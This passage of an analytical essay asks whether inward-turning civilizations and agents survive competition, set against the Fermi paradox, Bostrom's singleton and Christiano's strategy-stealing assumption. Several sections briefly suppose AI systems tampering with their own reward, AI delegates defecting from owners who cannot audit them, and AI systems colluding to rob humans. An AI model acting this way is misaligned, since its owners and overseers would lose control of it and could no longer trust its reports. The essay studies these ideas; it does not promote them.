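Suppose a civilization has a hot body and a cold one. Heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one can drive an engine that powers erasing bits, and the cold body can absorb the disorder, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space. The universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, so civilizations can compute now without leaving themselves worse off later.

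Waiting is worthwhile only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference it can exploit, such as those in temperature. Until then, the cooling of space is another reason to expand. Even inert matter is useful, because a civilization can build containers from it, trap some of today's radiation inside, and exploit the temperature difference once space is colder.

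This is a problem for the other hypotheses too. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible would want as much matter as possible, whatever the computing is for. Smart's and Ćirković's civilizations would stay small only if a limited amount of computing would satisfy them, or if they valued computing only when its results could quickly reach the centre. The same condition determined whether a single inward-turning agent would neglect resources.

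### One exception is enough

Hart objected to explanations of this type long before most of them were proposed. He considers the idea that advanced civilizations prefer spiritual contemplation to space travel. This might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega didn't visit the Earth in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC might have been less spiritual. Even if the Vegans never changed, the idea would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Such an explanation has to hold for every species, at every time after that species becomes capable of space travel.

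The numbers quickly become unfavourable to withdrawal. If each civilization withdraws for good with probability w, and the civilizations are independent, then all N of them do so with probability w<sup>N</sup>:

| Number of civilizations | w = 99% | w = 99.9% | w = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

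A tendency to withdraw could be reliable enough to count as a law of nature in the social sciences and still be far too weak to explain the Fermi paradox if civilizations are common, though it would be strong enough if there were only ten.

The same calculation applies to Hart's point about time. If a withdrawn civilization has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to expand each millennium, its chance of staying withdrawn is 37% over a million years and 0.005% over ten million.

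Sandberg and colleagues note that one unusual group within a civilization would be enough of an exception. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that "renegade" groups with slightly faster growth can dominate a human population within a few generations, so forecasts based on average behaviour tend to be too low. In the projections they use, an extra half a child per mother raises the world population in 2100 to almost 17 billion.

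### Could every civilization have the same reason?

The calculation assumes that civilizations withdraw independently of one another, so it doesn't apply if they all withdraw for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some law of technology or psychology makes withdrawal inevitable, and that otherwise each of the 1,000 civilizations withdraws independently with probability 99%. The chance that they all withdraw is then about 5%, almost entirely because of the possible law. That is more than a thousand times higher than if withdrawals were certain to be independent.

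Ćirković's general rule is to prefer answers to the paradox that need few independent causes. The idea that every civilization destroys itself in a nuclear war does badly by this rule, because it needs a separate war on each planet. A burst of gamma rays that wipes out complex life across much of the galaxy does better, because a single event affects many planets.

A shared pressure also has to produce the same result everywhere. Every evolved mind has to rely on cues, so all of them face Miller's Great Temptation, but they may differ in how well they resist it, and Miller thinks they do.

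Smart's hypothesis comes closer to what is needed. Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes his reply to the objection that some civilizations would not withdraw. He argues that any that stayed in normal space would be "developmental failures", which are very rare late in the life of any developing organism. He does allow for brief broadcasts, and for some engineering by young civilizations in small parts of a few galaxies.

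But embryos develop reliably because, over many generations, natural selection removed the genes that made them develop badly. It is unclear what comparable process would have made civilizations transcend reliably. A failed embryo dies, whereas a civilization that failed to transcend might go on to settle the galaxy. The table shows that such failures might have to be rarer than one in 100,000.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest a cause that rests on better-known physics. Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat. If human energy use keeps growing at its recent rate of about 2% a year, then by around 2400 it will either warm the Earth by some 12°C or require solar collectors over an unreasonably large part of the planet. Other civilizations would face similar limits, and those that survived might be the ones that learned to stop growing. Mullan and Haqq-Misra find this "sustainability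 solution" to the paradox compelling. But the limit applies only to energy used on the home planet, so a civilization could just as well respond by moving its industry into space.

Fear of self-copying probes could be another shared reason not to expand. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilization would build them, because a faulty line of probes might turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Wiley replies that engineers can build in checks that stop a faulty copy from working. Probes would have to be copied about 100 billion times to visit every star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. Many others do, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring, but it makes it harder to believe that every civilization would judge the risk too high.

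Finally, an old civilization could force the others to stay at home. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if humans lived in its territory, they might mistake its rules for a universal tendency. Such a power would resemble a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It would have to have spread to many stars to enforce its rules there, so not every civilization would have turned inward.

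### Colonies that stop

Expansion might also fail without any agreement among civilizations. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumes that ships can travel only a limited distance. Because messages between stars take years, each colony soon develops its own culture. With probability P, it becomes a civilization that founds further colonies.

In this model, the stars are points on a cubic grid, and ships can reach only the six nearest stars. A colonizing civilization settles all six, and each new colony then either continues colonizing or stops. Mathematicians call this percolation, after the way water seeps through porous rock in which some pores are blocked.

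The result depends on whether P is above a critical value, which is about 31% on this grid. Below it, every expansion eventually ends, leaving a cluster of settled stars whose outermost colonies have all stopped expanding. Well above it, settlement can spread without limit but leaves small empty pockets, each enclosed by colonies that have stopped expanding. Near the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be any size.

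This resembles the conversion model, except that colonies stop expanding instead of agents turning inward. A colony has five neighbours apart from the one that founded it. If all five were always free, expansion would continue as long as P was above 20%, since each colony would produce more than one colonizing successor on average. On a grid, neighbouring colonies often target the same star, which raises the threshold to 31%.

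Landis's model handles the objection about exceptions well because it includes them. Some civilizations expand, but too many of their descendants stop. The model also requires much less uniformity. On the grid, only 70% of colonies need to stop, whereas the independent civilizations in the table had to withdraw with a probability of at least 99.9%.

If P is above the critical value, the Earth would have to be in an empty pocket. This needn't be a great coincidence. A star certainly stays empty if all six of its neighbours have stopped. The probability of that is (1 − P)<sup>6</sup>, which is about 1.6% if P is 50%, but only one in a million if P is 90%.

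Centauri Dreams (2012), a website about interstellar travel, describes a later model of expansion that counts against the idea that Earth lies in an unsettled pocket. In several simulations, each covering 250,000 years, the largest empty region inside the settled area was about 30 light years across. Human radio signals would have been reaching the edge of a pocket that size for decades, so the modellers think it highly unlikely that Earth is in one and has gone unnoticed. Settlers could still have noticed humans and have no interest in them.

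Pockets might not last either, because stars move relative to one another. Near the Sun, they typically do so at tens of kilometres a second, or about one light year every 10,000 years. Over a few million years, an empty star would drift away from the colonies that had enclosed it and might pass close to others that were still expanding.

Wiley finds the percolation model's assumptions unnatural and probably unrealistic. A fixed maximum travel distance makes most sense for living passengers. If the travellers are computers, exploring and settling become the same activity, and a ship that can wait a thousand years can cross gaps that a living crew could not.

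Hart's objection about time applies here too, since in Landis's model a colony that stops never starts again. The model also assumes that a colony's choice doesn't depend on its parent's. If colonists pass on even some of their willingness to travel, most of those at the frontier will eventually be descendants of the most willing, and P will rise as the expansion proceeds. The model therefore depends on colonies being culturally independent. Landis expects this because signals are slow, but a machine could carry its instructions unchanged for a very long time.

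### Who inherits after the addicted

Miller doesn't expect everyone to succumb to the Great Temptation. If personality differences are partly inherited, some lineages will resist longer, and their descendants will evolve more self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. Miller sees the beginnings of this in religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists, and he predicts that such "practical-minded breeders" will inherit the Earth. He adds that similar aliens may already have inherited a few other planets.

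This applies the argument of the five premises to a species. It fits badly with Miller's answer to the paradox, because the heirs would be hard-working, patient and fond of large families, and these qualities would help them settle planets. They would also have had plenty of time. In the earlier example of an inherited indifference to a drug, a trait with a 1% advantage took about 17,000 years to spread to half the population. The median Earth-like planet is 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, and even a hundred times 17,000 years is less than a thousandth of that.

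The Great Temptation therefore explains the silence only if nearly every species dies out before lineages that resist it can take over, or if those lineages stay at home for some other reason. Miller expects them to value environmental stewardship, which might keep them there.

Turchin and Denkenberger also expect natural selection to work against wireheading in the long run. Most people today know about opiates and could get them, but have no interest in starting. Some minds might come to depend less on reward and more on rules about what one ought to do. Turchin and Denkenberger mainly question whether humanity has enough time to adapt, because people invent new pleasures much faster than they evolve. One species might fail to adapt in time, but it is hard to see why every species would.

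### What the silence can show

The simplest explanation of the silence is that nobody is out there. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that the paradox largely disappears once we account for how little anyone knows. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, summarizes their argument as saying that the uncertainty about biology is large enough to make it plausible that humans are alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

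The expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy can be high even when there is a large chance that there are none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life starts easily and the galaxy contains 1,000 other civilizations, and a 50% chance that life hardly ever starts and there are none. The expected number is 500, which makes an empty sky seem surprising even though its probability is 50%.

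We can extend the example to withdrawal. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 50% probability to there being no other civilizations. They give 1% to there being 1,000 that some law forces to withdraw, and 49% to there being 1,000 that each withdraw independently with probability 99%. Silence is certain in the first two cases and has a probability of 0.004% in the third. After finding the sky silent, they should be about 98% confident that there are no other civilizations and 2% confident that there are 1,000 forced to withdraw by a law. The probability of independent withdrawal falls to almost zero.

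The silence has doubled the probability of universal withdrawal, but rarity is still 50 times as likely. The 1% is arbitrary, and Smart would no doubt choose a higher figure. But whatever the starting figures, silence cannot shift the odds between two explanations that both predict it with certainty. That would take other evidence. If biologists found that intelligent life arises easily, rarity would become less likely and withdrawal more likely, as would every other late obstacle, such as self-destruction.

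Hart also complains that nobody has proposed a way to test explanations based on what aliens prefer. That may be too strict, since Smart's hypothesis predicts a few traces of young civilizations. But the prediction is hard to refute because the traces would be few and faint.

### Winners that have not arrived yet

We could see no sign of other civilizations even if resource-seeking ones were outcompeting others elsewhere. In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors published a model that distinguishes quiet civilizations from loud or "grabby" ones, which expand quickly and visibly change whatever they take over. In their model, no new civilization can arise in a region that a grabby one already controls. Observers who see an empty sky must therefore live in a region that no grabby civilization has reached.

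A civilization in the path of a fast expansion would get little warning. Suppose a civilization a billion light years from Earth begins to spread at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from the start of the spread takes a billion years to reach Earth, and the first ships take about 1.11 billion. Signs of the spread would therefore be visible from Earth only for the last 110 million years before the ships arrived. Resource-seeking civilizations could already have outcompeted the others and hold a large part of the universe without being visible from Earth.

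Withdrawn civilizations would count as quiet in this model. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that, if grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become grabby for us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. A higher rate would produce too many grabby civilizations. So in this model too, a galaxy full of contented civilizations would require them to be extremely uniform.

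### Computing at home and sending probes

Ivliev proposed in June 2026 that a civilization can turn inward and still expand. The proposal responds partly to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued earlier that year that civilizations will hand more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI system would see no point in building a galactic empire for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks the same system would want backups, because a civilization in one place can lose everything to a single disaster.

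A civilization with automated industry in space would need few of its resources to make backups. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light years, so launching one probe a year would be enough to send one to each star over 10,000 years. If each probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

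Ivliev writes the condition for sending them as

pV > c,

where p is the probability of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny, even a civilization that spends nearly everything on inner worlds should send some probes, unless it faces no danger or doesn't care about its long-term future.

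This is the case of the patient tamperer on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, because an impatient civilization would set V close to zero. The formula also omits the danger that the probes themselves pose. If colonies might become rivals, their cost includes the risk of a future war and may no longer be tiny. To address this, Ivliev proposes limiting and monitoring the copying. Still, the proposal needs only one old civilization to accept the bargain, since that one could fill a large region.

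Such an expansion would be hard to see, because the probes would be small, use little power and mostly stay dormant. Astronomers have looked for galaxies in which a civilization turns much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. Ivliev takes this as evidence only against conspicuous civilizations. Small, inactive machines could be on the Moon or among the asteroids, where few people have searched. Ivliev still thinks the best explanation is that no old civilization near enough to reach the Earth ever developed such an industry, because the alternatives require either great secrecy or universal restraint.

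Because civilizations could expand without being noticed, the silence is even weaker evidence of what they want. Telescopes can detect how much energy a civilization uses, but not whether it uses that energy for simulations or for mining. Even a civilization that lives in simulations and keeps depots around a million stars might be undetectable from Earth.

Even if every civilization had withdrawn, that would not show that inward-turning agents win when they have to compete. They would have survived because they had no rivals, so premise 4 would have failed and the other premises would remain untested. Loeb suggests looking for the waste of sealed civilizations. A faint source of waste heat surrounded by untouched planets would at least show that a capable civilization can leave resources alone. Finding a long-lived withdrawn civilization next to an expanding one would be a better test, because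 it would show that a civilization can leave resources alone and still survive beside a rival.

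## How inward-turning agents could survive competition

Premise 5 is that nothing stops the competition. A government, a favourable technology or an agent's own planning might stop it, or at least keep inward-turning agents from losing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) doubts that anything short of a singleton could do this reliably. His argument applies to anyone who spends resources on things they enjoy, not only to inward-turning agents.

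### Hobbyists and full-time workers

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for agents that are conscious and spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as love, art and games. He imagines them competing with agents that spend everything on fitness.

In the first of his two scenarios, people live as uploads, which are computer emulations of scanned human brains. An upload that has to do its accounts can rent an arithmetic program instead of doing the sums itself. Later it can rent a language program to put its thoughts into words and a decision-making program to run its life. More efficient competitors gradually displace the uploads that keep doing these jobs themselves. The result could be a society far richer and cleverer than ours with nobody conscious in it. In the second scenario the workers are still conscious, but the fittest of them do only dull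 work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

People today have a good deal of leisure despite competition, but Bostrom thinks this could be temporary. The economy has outgrown the population for two centuries because most people don't want as many children as possible and children take years to grow up. An upload could instantly make an adult copy of itself. If uploads doubled every day, one would become a billion within a month, and incomes would fall until most uploads could barely pay for the computers they ran on. Settling space would not help for long, because the territory within reach grows much more slowly than an unchecked population.

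In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2023) describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi calls a future that comes about in this way an "evolutionary future". Modern technology may have changed too fast for selection to spread the institutions that suit it best, but selection will have time to do so if technology eventually stops changing.

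The argument applies to inward-turning agents only to the extent that they consume resources. Suppose an agent uses a billionth of its resources each year to keep its reward register at the maximum, and reinvests the rest as well as its rivals do. Its share of all resources would take about 690 million years to fall from half to a third. An agent that wants rich simulations could lose its share faster, because it can always use more computing power.

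### Whether enjoyment could pay for itself

Selection might preserve enjoyment if enjoyment were useful. Humans danced and joked long before modern prosperity, perhaps because such displays are signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow a huge tail, so the tail shows peahens that he is healthy. Bostrom accepts that future agents might also need displays, but gives reasons not to count on it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that copy themselves don't need mates. Inspection may also replace display, as when a bank checks a customer's accounts instead of judging by their expensive watch. And some displays are wasteful, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

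Signalling helps inward-turning agents even less, because nobody else sees what happens in a private simulation. These agents could impress others only by showing how much computing power they can waste.

Good feelings could also help guide action. The philosopher David Pearce argues that uniform bliss is not evolutionarily stable, because people who felt equally wonderful whatever they did would have no reason to raise children, and people whose feelings still varied would replace them. Pearce prefers "information-sensitive gradients of well-being", in which life always feels good but some things feel better than others.

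Gradients matter because an agent chooses between plans by comparing their rewards. If a designer adds 10 to the reward at every step, two plans of equal length gain the same amount, so the agent chooses between them as it did before. A longer life becomes, if anything, more attractive. But if the designer sets every reward to 10, all plans of equal length are tied. An agent that could foresee its own death would still protect itself, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, but it would have no reason to do anything else, including making copies. Selection therefore acts against bliss that never varies, but a high average level of happiness need not put an agent at a disadvantage. Gómez Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, notes that people with a hyperthymic temperament, who are unusually cheerful from birth, are highly active.

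Gómez Emilsson is nevertheless worried about "pure replicators", intelligent agents that don't care how good or bad any experience feels, including their own. They put all their energy into surviving and reproducing, even if this means continual suffering. Their main advantage is that they put none of it into making the world better. Our genes are presumably pure replicators, yet they produced minds that love. So selection for replication can produce minds that care about experience, but it may not keep doing so.

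In a 2025 talk about whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also left open how bleak a world of pure competition would be. Such a world would contain a lot of consciousness if every intelligent mind that models itself is conscious. He was less hopeful that it would contain much pleasure, and thought the prospect bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

### A singleton or an enforced agreement

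Bostrom sees only two ways to save eudaemonic agents from fitter competitors. The first is to prevent those competitors from arising. Uploads could compare every copy with the original before running it, which would practically eliminate copying errors. But agents also change as they learn, and combining old abilities with new ones can have unforeseen effects. Some people alive today would gladly give up all leisure to make more copies of themselves, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

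The second way is to change which agents are fit, for example by taxing agents that only work and subsidizing those that enjoy themselves. The tax could be low. In the earlier example, inward-turning agents' holdings grow by 4% a year and resource-seeking agents' by 5%. If a government wanted the inward-turning agents to keep a tenth of all resources, it could levy 0.1% a year on the resource-seeking agents' holdings and pay it to the inward-turning ones, which would bring both growth rates to 4.9%. In general, the levy is the difference in growth rates multiplied by the share to be kept, so maintaining a small minority requires only a small levy.

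A voluntary fund would probably not be enough. A million people may all want enjoyment to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

A national government has a similar problem. The country in the example grows by 4.9% a year, while a neighbour with only resource-seeking agents grows by 5%. The levy has stopped the competition between agents within the country, but the country still competes with its neighbour and gradually falls behind. Its government might even abandon the levy early because it foresees this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no neighbours, could control evolution permanently.

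A singleton could be a world state, but Bostrom's examples also include an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a universal moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Assadi treats strong agreements among several powers as a separate possibility. Such agreements work best when everyone loses by competing. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have fewer weapons, so both have reason to sign a treaty if each can check that the other keeps it. An agent that values growth or weapons for their own sake gains nothing from such a treaty, so others would have to force it to comply.

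Suppressing competition could do great harm. Bostrom warns that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that is global and permanent. Carlsmith compares preventing dangerous competitors to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A regime that suppresses competitors might also suppress experiment and learning, or it might be incompetent and have nobody to replace it.

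The weakest point for inward-turning agents is that a singleton ends the competition without guaranteeing their survival. Whoever controls it decides who benefits, and could forbid wireheading as easily as subsidize it. Another danger, which Assadi notes, is that the whole problem returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Carlsmith accepts that a civilization that had restrained its own competitiveness would lose to a fully grown rival that hadn't, but guesses that life is too rare for the two to meet.

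### Defence that is cheaper than attack

An inward-turning agent doesn't need to grow as fast as its rivals if they can't take what it has. Assadi lists a strong defensive advantage among the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, alongside a world government and strong coordination. If attack is hard enough, each community can ignore the competition and live as it likes.

How much an agent must spend on defence depends on what an attacker wants. Suppose that overcoming each unit of defence costs an attacker k units, and that an agent spends a fraction s of its holdings on defence. If its holdings are D, conquest costs the attacker ksD and yields at most the remaining (1 − s)D. Attack doesn't pay if

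ks ≥ 1 − s, which rearranges to s ≥ 1/(1 + k).

If overcoming a defence takes ten times the resources that went into it, attacking the agent stops being profitable once the agent devotes about 9% of its holdings to defence. If it takes the same amount, the agent has to devote half, and if it takes half as much, two thirds. These shares don't depend on the attacker's size. A rival a million times larger could still win, but it would lose resources by doing so, and a resource-seeking agent would do better to use them elsewhere.

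This protection can fail. A rival might accept the immediate loss from attacking in order to remove a future competitor or capture something it can't get elsewhere. A new weapon could also lower k after the agent had stopped paying attention to the outside world. An agent that turned inward with a 9% defence budget would then need someone to tell it that it now needed 50%.

Nobody knows the value of k for wars between stars. Carlsmith said he often meets people who are confident that defence has the advantage in space, but he was not persuaded. A commenter on his talk put the probability that it does at about 80%, and estimated that leaving growth-loving agents unrestrained would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Another comment described a case in which ordinary defence would be useless. If agents could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into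 a lower-energy state, even a weak one could destroy everything unless somebody prevented it everywhere.

Relying on secure property rights would take fewer resources than building walls and weapons. Strong agents may respect weak owners' property because the same rules protect the strong from anyone stronger. Few people over 80 could fight off the rest of society, but a country that seized all their wealth would make everyone else wonder who was next. The argument is weaker if the victims are a clearly distinct group. For example, AI systems could agree to rob only humans and keep respecting one another's property.

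Another reason not to rely on property rights, according to Bostrom, is that agents that only work are more productive and could use their wealth to influence the law. But he doesn't think a war for resources would necessarily eliminate eudaemonic agents, because each side would probably include both agents that enjoy themselves and agents that don't. If agents could inspect one another's minds and bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for protection while the war was still undecided, and their allies could not abandon them after winning.

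Even a perfectly secure agent's share of resources shrinks while others settle unclaimed territory. Bostrom would count that as a disaster too, because the resources could have served a better purpose, but an agent that only wants its own register to stay at the maximum would have no reason to mind.

### Leaving the work to others

An agent could also live inwardly while others defend it and deal with the outside world on its behalf. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The guard can be as strong and alert as any burglar even if the children are not. Similarly, people in a simulation might own AI systems that compete in the outside world and send back enough resources to run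 the simulation.

Delegation slows growth by whatever the owners consume, plus any efficiency lost in making the delegates obedient. Its weakest point is that the delegates don't need the owners, so competition can start again among the delegates, favoring those that keep their earnings. Suppose 100 equally wealthy delegates each earn 5% a year and send home a twentieth of their earnings, so that their holdings grow by 4.75%. If one of them stops sending earnings home, its holdings grow by the full 5%. The defector and its copies would control half of the delegates' combined wealth after about 1,800 years, assuming nobody stopped them.

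The owners could switch off a delegate that stopped paying them, but they would have to notice, and people who spend their lives in a simulation are badly placed to audit a distant business. They could appoint other AI systems as auditors, but those would need auditing too. This regress may be harmless if delegates can't easily change their goals or collude. Otherwise, it could cause the arrangement to fail.

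A delegate may also do badly because it is loyal. Wei Dai raised this problem with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in the discussion of Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. An AI system that respects its user's wishes will also act on the user's mistakes, which a rival system without a user can exploit. Christiano replied that the relevant wish is for the system to gain influence that the user can later direct, rather than something as narrow as starting a car company, and that the system can use all its own knowledge to work out how. Wei Dai suspected Christiano of treating the user's wishes as narrow when arguing that such a system would be safe, and as broad when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano denied that this hid any important problem.

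An inward-turning owner may have an advantage over an owner with more complicated wishes, because a reliable delegate would be easier to build for it. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the same debate, observes that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check. "Keep this register at its maximum and this machine supplied with power" is a much clearer instruction than "make the world good".

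### Competing first and enjoying later

An agent can also postpone its enjoyment. It behaves exactly like a resource-seeking agent until it has won all it can, and only then turns inward.

Inward-turning agents can keep a much larger share of resources if they delay enjoyment until growth stops. Suppose they and resource-seeking agents each start with half of all resources. Holdings grow by 5% a year if the owner reinvests everything and by 4% if the owner uses some for enjoyment, and growth stops once the total has increased a thousandfold. If the inward-turning agents use some of their resources for enjoyment from the beginning, they end up with about 19% of the total. If they reinvest everything until growth stops, which takes about 138 years, they keep their half.

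Christiano stated the general principle as the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an AI system with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that wins about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that is useful for many purposes. If humans controlled 99% of all resources, for instance, they could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy whatever it did. They could then expect to keep about 99%. The name comes from a proof about certain board games, in which the first player can use any winning strategy that the second player might have.

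Christiano described this as an assumption to make in an argument, and much of the discussion concerned the ways it can fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts them into three kinds. First, some goals are easier to pursue than others, such as goals that are easy to check. Second, competition is not always over a fixed prize, so a group can gain by threatening to destroy everything or by leaving larger groups to provide things that benefit everyone. Third, people want to stay alive and sane as well as gain long-term influence, which puts them at a disadvantage against a rival without such wishes.

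The third problem is the most serious for inward-turning agents because many of them want their reward now. Christiano answered the human version of this problem by saying that people who care less about the long run will have less influence over it, but that this is a one-time loss, not a disadvantage that keeps growing. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing most of the future's potential value.

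Carl Shulman had applied similar reasoning to space settlement in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge, so an extra instruction to create happy lives once the expansion is over might increase its stored information by a billionth. Since the probe also carries engines, fuel and tools, the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at nearly the speed of light. Accidents such as meteorite collisions would matter far more.

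The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race between probes covers only some billions of light years. Without that limit, an advantage of even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would get ahead and surround the slower ones.

Carlsmith doubts that the Locusts' advantage is always so small. They might burn most of each new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A civilization that wanted to use the galaxy for something would hesitate to do the same, and it couldn't make a deal with the Locusts because they like burning galaxies. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources early on, whenever this increased the total they could finally use. Near the end, extra speed would gain them little, so they would stop, and only the Locusts would go on burning. Who is right depends on how much faster a civilization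 could travel by burning a galaxy, and that depends on unsettled engineering questions.

Postponement also works only if the agent keeps its purpose while it waits. Until the end, an agent that has forgotten what it was saving for behaves exactly like one that remembers, so competition does not select for agents that remember. If the chance of losing the purpose were 1% in each generation of probes, almost no lineages would still have it after 1,000 generations, but if the chance were one in a million, 99.9% would. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to keep such losses very low, and Tomasik also expects AI systems to preserve their goals more carefully than humans do.

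Even if probes are copied without errors, those that learn may change what they want. An agent that has pursued growth for a million years might come to value it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an agent gives others it trusts the power to undo changes that its earlier self would have rejected. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to supervise. A lineage that spent no resources on such precautions might outcompete those that did.

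Finally, the agent has to stop postponing at some point. Suppose its holdings grow at a rate g while it waits, and it discounts later enjoyment at a rate ρ. Using everything at time T is then worth

e<sup>(g − ρ)T</sup>.

If g is greater than ρ, this always increases with T, so the agent would always do better by waiting another year and would never enjoy anything. A limit on growth, such as the one in Shulman's finite race, solves this problem. As the available territory runs out, g falls, and the agent stops when g reaches ρ.

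Rivals could retake captured star systems, and if those systems are hard to defend, the agents may have to put all their resources into weapons even after the expansion ends. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Shulman's argument, agreed that patient competitors could keep a large part of what they won, but thought the plan needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

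Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker doesn't need to postpone enjoyment, because it can overwrite its reward and compete at the same time. Postponement matters for agents whose enjoyment takes up their attention or a large part of their resources.

### Which conditions favour which outcome

Assadi suggests a way to estimate how likely competition is to decide the future. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, then it is at least as likely as having none of the three. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a world government, a 50% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 80%. Assadi uses the method to show how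 confident one must be to dismiss an evolutionary future, and doesn't defend particular figures.

The estimate doesn't settle what would happen to inward-turning agents. They might survive unrestrained competition if their satisfaction is cheap or if they can postpone it, and they might disappear under a world government that disapproves of them. Their prospects depend on a combination of conditions:

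| Outcome for inward-turning agents | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| They disappear | Attack is cheap, nobody enforces property rights, and turning inward makes them neglect threats |
| They survive with a shrinking share | Defence is cheap or property is secure, but others can settle unclaimed territory |
| They keep their share | A singleton subsidizes them, their satisfaction costs almost nothing, or they postpone it in a race that ends |
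| They hold nearly everything | A singleton turns inward itself and no outsider arrives |

Copying goals reliably helps in every row except the first, because a subsidy, a delegate or a long wait is useless to a lineage that no longer has its original goals. The third outcome is harder to reach when rivals value growth for its own sake, because nothing others offer would persuade them to slow down.

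Timing also matters. A levy of 0.1% a year is easy to introduce while its supporters are still powerful, but nearly impossible once the agents who would pay it own almost everything. Bostrom suggests that a singleton should delay settling space until it can give every colonist a lasting desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. If even one ship of colonists left early without this desire, their descendants could settle much of the reachable universe first and compete with the singleton.
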